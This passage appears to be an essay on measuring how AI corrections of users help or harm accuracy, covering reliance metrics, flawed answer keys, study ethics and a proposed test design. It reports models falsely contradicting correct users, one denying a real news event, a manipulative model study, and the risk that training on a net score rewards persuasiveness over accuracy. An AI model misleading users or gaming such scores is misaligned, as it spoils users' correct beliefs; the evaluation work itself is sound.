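People may not use their confidence in this way even when it is informative. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 Americans estimated from photographs of faces the probability that each person was over 21. They could then revise each estimate after seeing a short AI recommendation. If the recommendation is right 80% of the time, someone who is 95% sure and sees a contrary one should drop to about 83%, while someone at 50% should drop to 20%. The less certain person should move further, but in the experiment the largest movements came from people whose extreme estimates the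 AI had contradicted. The recommendations gave only a verdict, without arguments.

### Isn't it reasonable to defer?

If a model is usually more accurate than the person it corrects, accepting its corrections is sensible, even though some will be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should follow the AI, and that is still the right decision if the AI turns out to be wrong. They also describe two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged only by results, following the AI would be appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

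Fok and Weld call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which counts as appropriate when a person follows whichever party is more likely to be right. By that standard, accepting a mistaken correction is not necessarily a failure.

Deferring to a model can be reasonable, so accepting its mistaken corrections is a poor measure of gullibility. But a pushback evaluation is supposed to grade the model. If the model persuades someone to change a quiz answer from Canberra to Sydney, the answer key is wrong whether or not trusting the model was sensible. The more reasonable it is to defer, the less users can protect themselves, and the more important it is that the model not contradict people who are right.

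Deferring to a model is also reasonable less often than the model's reputation suggests. The user with 95% accuracy in the table above should usually keep their answer when a model with 90% accuracy disagrees. To know that, they would need both accuracy figures for that kind of question, and few users have either.

Fok and Weld prefer to judge a person and an AI by their overall performance together. This answers much of the objection, because overall performance reflects both the errors that deferring to the AI fixes and the errors it causes.

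### Counting the answers that improve and the answers that get worse

Corrections change the share of users with the right answer by

net change = (1 − *u*) × *c* × *s* − *u* × *f* × *t*.

Here *c* is the share of wrong users whom the model rightly corrects, and *f* is the false-correction rate. Users accept right corrections at rate *s* and mistaken ones at rate *t*. The part before the minus sign is the share of all users who go from wrong to right, and the part after it is the share who go from right to wrong.

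If people accept right and mistaken corrections equally often, then *s* = *t* and

net change = *s* × [(1 − *u*) × *c* − *u* × *f*].

Persuasiveness now determines only the size of the effect. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on the part in brackets, which is positive when *c*/*f* is greater than *u*/(1 − *u*). For the effect to be good, the model must correct wrong users at more than 4 times the rate at which it contradicts right ones if 80% of users are right, and more than 19 times if 95% are right.

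Two invented models show how much this can matter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong users it rightly corrects (*c*) | 90% | 70% |
| Right users it contradicts (*f*) | 10% | 1% |
| Corrections that users accept (*s* = *t*) | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong users who end up right (*c* × *s*) | 63% | 42% |
| Net change if 80% of users start out right | +7.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Net change if 95% of users start out right | −3.5 points | +1.5 points |

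Model A would score much higher than model B on a test that included only wrong users, since it fixes 63% of their errors and B fixes 42%. If 80% of users are right, B is slightly better. If 95% are right, A causes a net loss of 3.5 points, which would grow to 4.5 if A were more persuasive and users accepted 90% of its corrections instead of 70%.

Model A behaves just like the 90%-accurate model in the first table would if it disputed every answer that differed from its own. A is a better choice than B as long as fewer than about 77% of users are right, so it might suit students who are new to a subject. B stays helpful until more than 98.6% of users are right.

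If users accepted 70% of model A's right corrections but fewer than a third of its wrong ones, the model would do some good even when 95% of users were already right.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice already measure *s* and *t* under other names. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have each person answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They exclude cases where the AI's answer matched the person's first answer, because those cases can't show whether the AI had any influence. They calculate two rates from the rest.

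Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer, so it corresponds to *s*. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their answer, which is 1 − *t*. Discernment is then

*s* − *t* = relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance − 1.

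Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment illustrates why the subtraction matters. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

| | Switched to right advice (*s*) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (1 − *t*) | Discernment (*s* − *t*) |
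|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 1.5 points |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 8.3 points |

People gave up 28.1% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 29.6% of their wrong answers when it was right. These rates are almost the same, so people were reluctant to change their minds and showed hardly any ability to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.9% of right answers that people kept as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. Highlighting made people more likely to accept right advice and did not significantly change how they treated wrong advice. This is some evidence that it helped them tell the two apart, although the increase in *s* was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

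Schemmer and colleagues point out that two-step experiments may change how people react to advice, because people who have already thought about a question may, for example, cling to their first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study the one-step case instead, partly because many real decisions involve no separate human judgment before the advice. The two-step design is still the realistic one for mistaken corrections, because the user must already have taken a position for the AI to correct it.

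Two-step designs, which record people's answers before and after the advice, are also common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched. Raees and Papangelis note that agreement and switching rates don't show whether people were right to agree or switch.

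Schoeffer and colleagues use an example to show that the same agreement rate can go with very different accuracy. An AI is right on 7 of 10 questions, and a person follows it on 7 of the 10. If the person follows it only when it is right, they get all 10 right. If they choose as badly as possible, they get 4. If they can't tell good recommendations from bad, they average 5.8, less than the 7 they would get by always following the AI.

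Changing how an AI presents its advice can raise *s* and *t* together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more willing to switch to correct advice than explanations based only on features of the case did. They also made people worse at keeping their correct answers when the AI was wrong. A test that measured only how many errors people fixed would have recorded an improvement.

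A measure that covers both right and wrong advice can still mislead if it combines them into one score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but it found no sign that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the combined score.

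*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects by comparing real people with two ideal decision-makers. The first makes the best possible choice whenever the AI disagrees with them. The second has to follow the AI as often as the real people do, but picks the best occasions. The difference between the two ideals is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the difference between the second ideal and the real people is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

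Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment with questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers who ran it had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed, but calculated that this reduced people's performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. Their main analysis exaggerates that loss because its ideal people in effect know the answers, but they report the same conclusions with a less demanding ideal. In cases like this, a general warning to trust the AI less would do little good, because it would lower *s* along with *t*.

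### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures work only if the tester knows who is right. But answer keys contain errors, and even a few can badly distort the false-correction rate.

Suppose 2% of the claims that a key lists as true are in fact false. A model wrongly disputes 1% of true claims and rightly disputes 90% of false ones. Its measured false-correction rate will be

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 2.8%,

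nearly three times the real rate. The same share of errors among the claims listed as false would lower its measured rate of right corrections only from 90% to about 88%. A perfect model would appear to contradict 2% of right users, while a timid one that never contradicts right users and catches only 20% of errors would appear to contradict 0.4%. So a flawed key favors models that rarely correct anyone.

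The exam behind *Pushback in a Haystack* also had flaws, so experts should recheck every supposedly true claim that a model disputes. They should do this without seeing the model's reply, because a persuasive but wrong argument could mislead them too. Mixing in claims that no model disputed would keep them from assuming every item is suspect.

Answer keys also go out of date. A key from 2024 would list 146 known moons for Saturn, but astronomers announced another 128 in March 2025. Testers still using that key would penalize a model for rightly correcting a user from 146 to 274, and credit it for "correcting" a user from 274 to 146. They should therefore record when they last checked each item and check it again before each run. Dropping recent facts would be simpler, but it would remove the kind of question on which ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture.

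Some questions have no settled answer. If historians disagree about the main cause of a war, a user who names one cause is neither right nor wrong, so the item can't count toward *c* or *f*. A test can still include such questions in a separate part, where the best reply tells the user that experts disagree. A model that flatly contradicts the user on one of these questions makes an error, but a different one from denying an established fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

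### Right rejections with false replacements

A reply that rejects Sydney and offers Melbourne shouldn't count toward *c*, because Melbourne is also wrong, or toward *f*, because the user was already wrong. Even if the user believes the reply, their accuracy doesn't change.

A score of zero understates the harm if the user now feels sure of Melbourne after being told their first answer was wrong. The simplest solution is to report a third figure, the share of users who start with a wrong answer and are given a different wrong answer. Testers can also avoid the issue in part of the test by having the user mention both options, as in "I can't remember whether it's Canberra or Sydney, but I think it's Sydney."

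### When some errors matter more than others

The net change treats every answer alike, but a patient who is talked out of a real allergy to penicillin may lose far more than another gains from learning that they don't have one. If *G* is the benefit of fixing a wrong answer and *L* is the harm of spoiling a right one, then

net benefit = *G* × (1 − *u*) × *c* × *s* − *L* × *u* × *f* × *t*.

In the example of the two invented models, with 80% of users right, model A's advantage over no corrections shrinks from 7.0 to 1.4 when *L* is twice as large as *G*, while model B's falls only from 7.9 to 7.4. Guo and colleagues' method can also include such differences because it measures losses in payoffs rather than the number of errors.

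Choosing the weights is harder than using them. People's behavior offers some clues, but it is hard to interpret. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people a fictitious AI's verdicts on whether personal stories were true. The more confident the verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when it was an accusation of lying. The researchers suggest that people may have been avoiding the social consequences of a false accusation. But participants also overestimated their ability to detect lies, so we can't infer from their reluctance how much worse they thought a false accusation was than a missed lie.

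A general test should probably leave out the weights and report results on medical, legal and everyday questions separately, so that a hospital and a quiz app can each apply their own weights.

### The ethics of testing with wrong answers

To measure *t*, researchers have to show people mistaken corrections and see whether they believe them. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would learn the details at the end. The study's questions were on topics such as physics puzzles, where a false belief does little harm before then.

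Telling people the truth afterwards seems to work reasonably well, judging by the corrective conversations Costello and colleagues tested. Those conversations were tailored to what each person had heard, so a short notice that "some of the information was inaccurate" may achieve less. A debriefing should name each false claim, give the right answer and show a source.

Using errors that models have already made reduces the ethical problem somewhat, because researchers don't have to invent new falsehoods or instruct a model to be as persuasive as possible. They still choose to expose people to the errors, so a test with questions about drug doses, for example, would need clinicians working on imaginary patients.

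Debriefing also conflicts with measuring how long the false beliefs last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people, measured beliefs only right after a conversation with a manipulative model and lists the lack of a later measurement as a limitation. To find out whether people still believe a mistaken correction after a month, researchers would have to leave them misinformed that long. It seems better to debrief everyone immediately and use a later survey to check whether the debriefing worked.

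### One score or several?

Developers can use a single score to compare versions of a model. A model can't raise the net change by contradicting everyone, as it could with a score based only on false claims. A single score also puts mistaken corrections on the same scale as right ones, so testers have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

But very different models can have the same score. Suppose model C rightly corrects half of the users who are wrong, never contradicts those who are right, and gets 70% of its corrections accepted. If 80% of users are right, its net change is +7.0 points, the same as model A's. Among 1,000 users, A fixes 126 wrong answers and spoils 56 right ones, while C fixes 70 and spoils none. Many people would prefer C, but they couldn't tell the two models apart by their scores.

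The net change also rewards persuasiveness whenever a model's corrections do more good than harm. If model B became more persuasive and users accepted 90% of its corrections instead of 60%, its score when 80% of users are already right would rise from 7.9 to 11.9 points. It would be no more accurate, and the number of right users it misled would rise by half, from about 5 in 1,000 to about 7. A developer who trained a model to maximize this score might find it easier to make the model more persuasive than more accurate. The more persuasive model would do more damage wherever its corrections were less reliable than in the test.

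Changes in overall accuracy can also mask opposing changes in subsets of the results. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found this by reporting results separately for right and wrong users, and within each group by the correct answer. For instance, a model that has become more inclined to answer "no" will score higher on some questions and lower on others.

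The case for separate figures is therefore stronger. Testers can calculate the net change for any group of users from *c*, *f*, *s* and *t*, but they can't recover those four figures from the net change. If they need a single number for ranking, they could calculate the net change for several values of *u* and disqualify any model for which *f* × *t*, the share of users who were right that it misleads, exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1%, model A would fail at 7% and model B would pass at 0.6%. For training, it would be safer to reward *c* and penalize *f*, and leave persuasion out of the target.

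### A minimal design

A workable test can have one part that involves only the model and another that involves people.

The first part starts with 1,000 factual questions, each with two plausible answers, sampled from subjects that people ask about. Each question appears in two messages with nearly identical wording, one in which the user favors the right answer and one in which the user favors the wrong one. The right answer should be "yes" about as often as "no", and should come first in the message about half the time. Nobody tells the model to mislead or disagree. Graders who have the answer key record whether each reply agrees with the user, disagrees and gives the right answer, disagrees and gives a wrong one, or takes no position.

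These replies provide *c* and *f*. If the model contradicts 1% of a thousand messages from users who are right, that is only ten mistaken corrections, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 such messages, the test could hardly distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 4%.

Ten mistaken corrections are too few for the second part, since one unusually convincing reply could dominate the results. The testers can collect about 40 by finding more questions that the model gets wrong when asked neutrally, but they should leave the added questions out when calculating *f*.

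The second part needs about 600 people. Each answers about 30 questions and rates their confidence, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Those researchers first tried their questions on 90 people to see how hard they were. That step is worth copying because a mistaken correction can only be tested on people who start out right. After answering, 400 randomly chosen participants see some of the model's actual replies to people who gave the same answers. Each person sees about two right corrections, two mistaken ones and four replies that agree with them, so that disagreement doesn't give away the study's purpose. They then state what they think the model said, answer again and rate their confidence again.

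The other 200 people answer the same questions twice without seeing any replies, and the testers subtract this group's switching rates from *s* and *t*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise compares how many people switched sides after talking to a model with how many switched in a group without AI.

With 400 people, the test would collect up to 800 responses to each kind of correction. If all the responses were independent, roughly 390 would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between *s* and *t* about 80% of the time. The test needs more than that because each person responds several times and many people see the same reply, so the responses aren't independent.

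Participants should be free to look things up. Jones and colleagues told theirs not to, which helps isolate the effect of the argument but removes a defense that users normally have. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded how many web pages people visited before answering. Doing the same here would show whether people check wrong corrections more often than right ones.

Written replies make the study cheap to run and ensure that everyone who sees a given correction sees the same wording. They can't show how the model responds when a user argues back. It might withdraw a mistaken correction or defend it with further false claims. To find out, a smaller group could discuss the same questions with the model in live conversations.

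The results should include *c*, *f*, *s*, *t* and *s* − *t*, with confidence intervals, and the net change at *u* = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Each participant gets a full debriefing at the end of the session and a short follow-up survey a week later.
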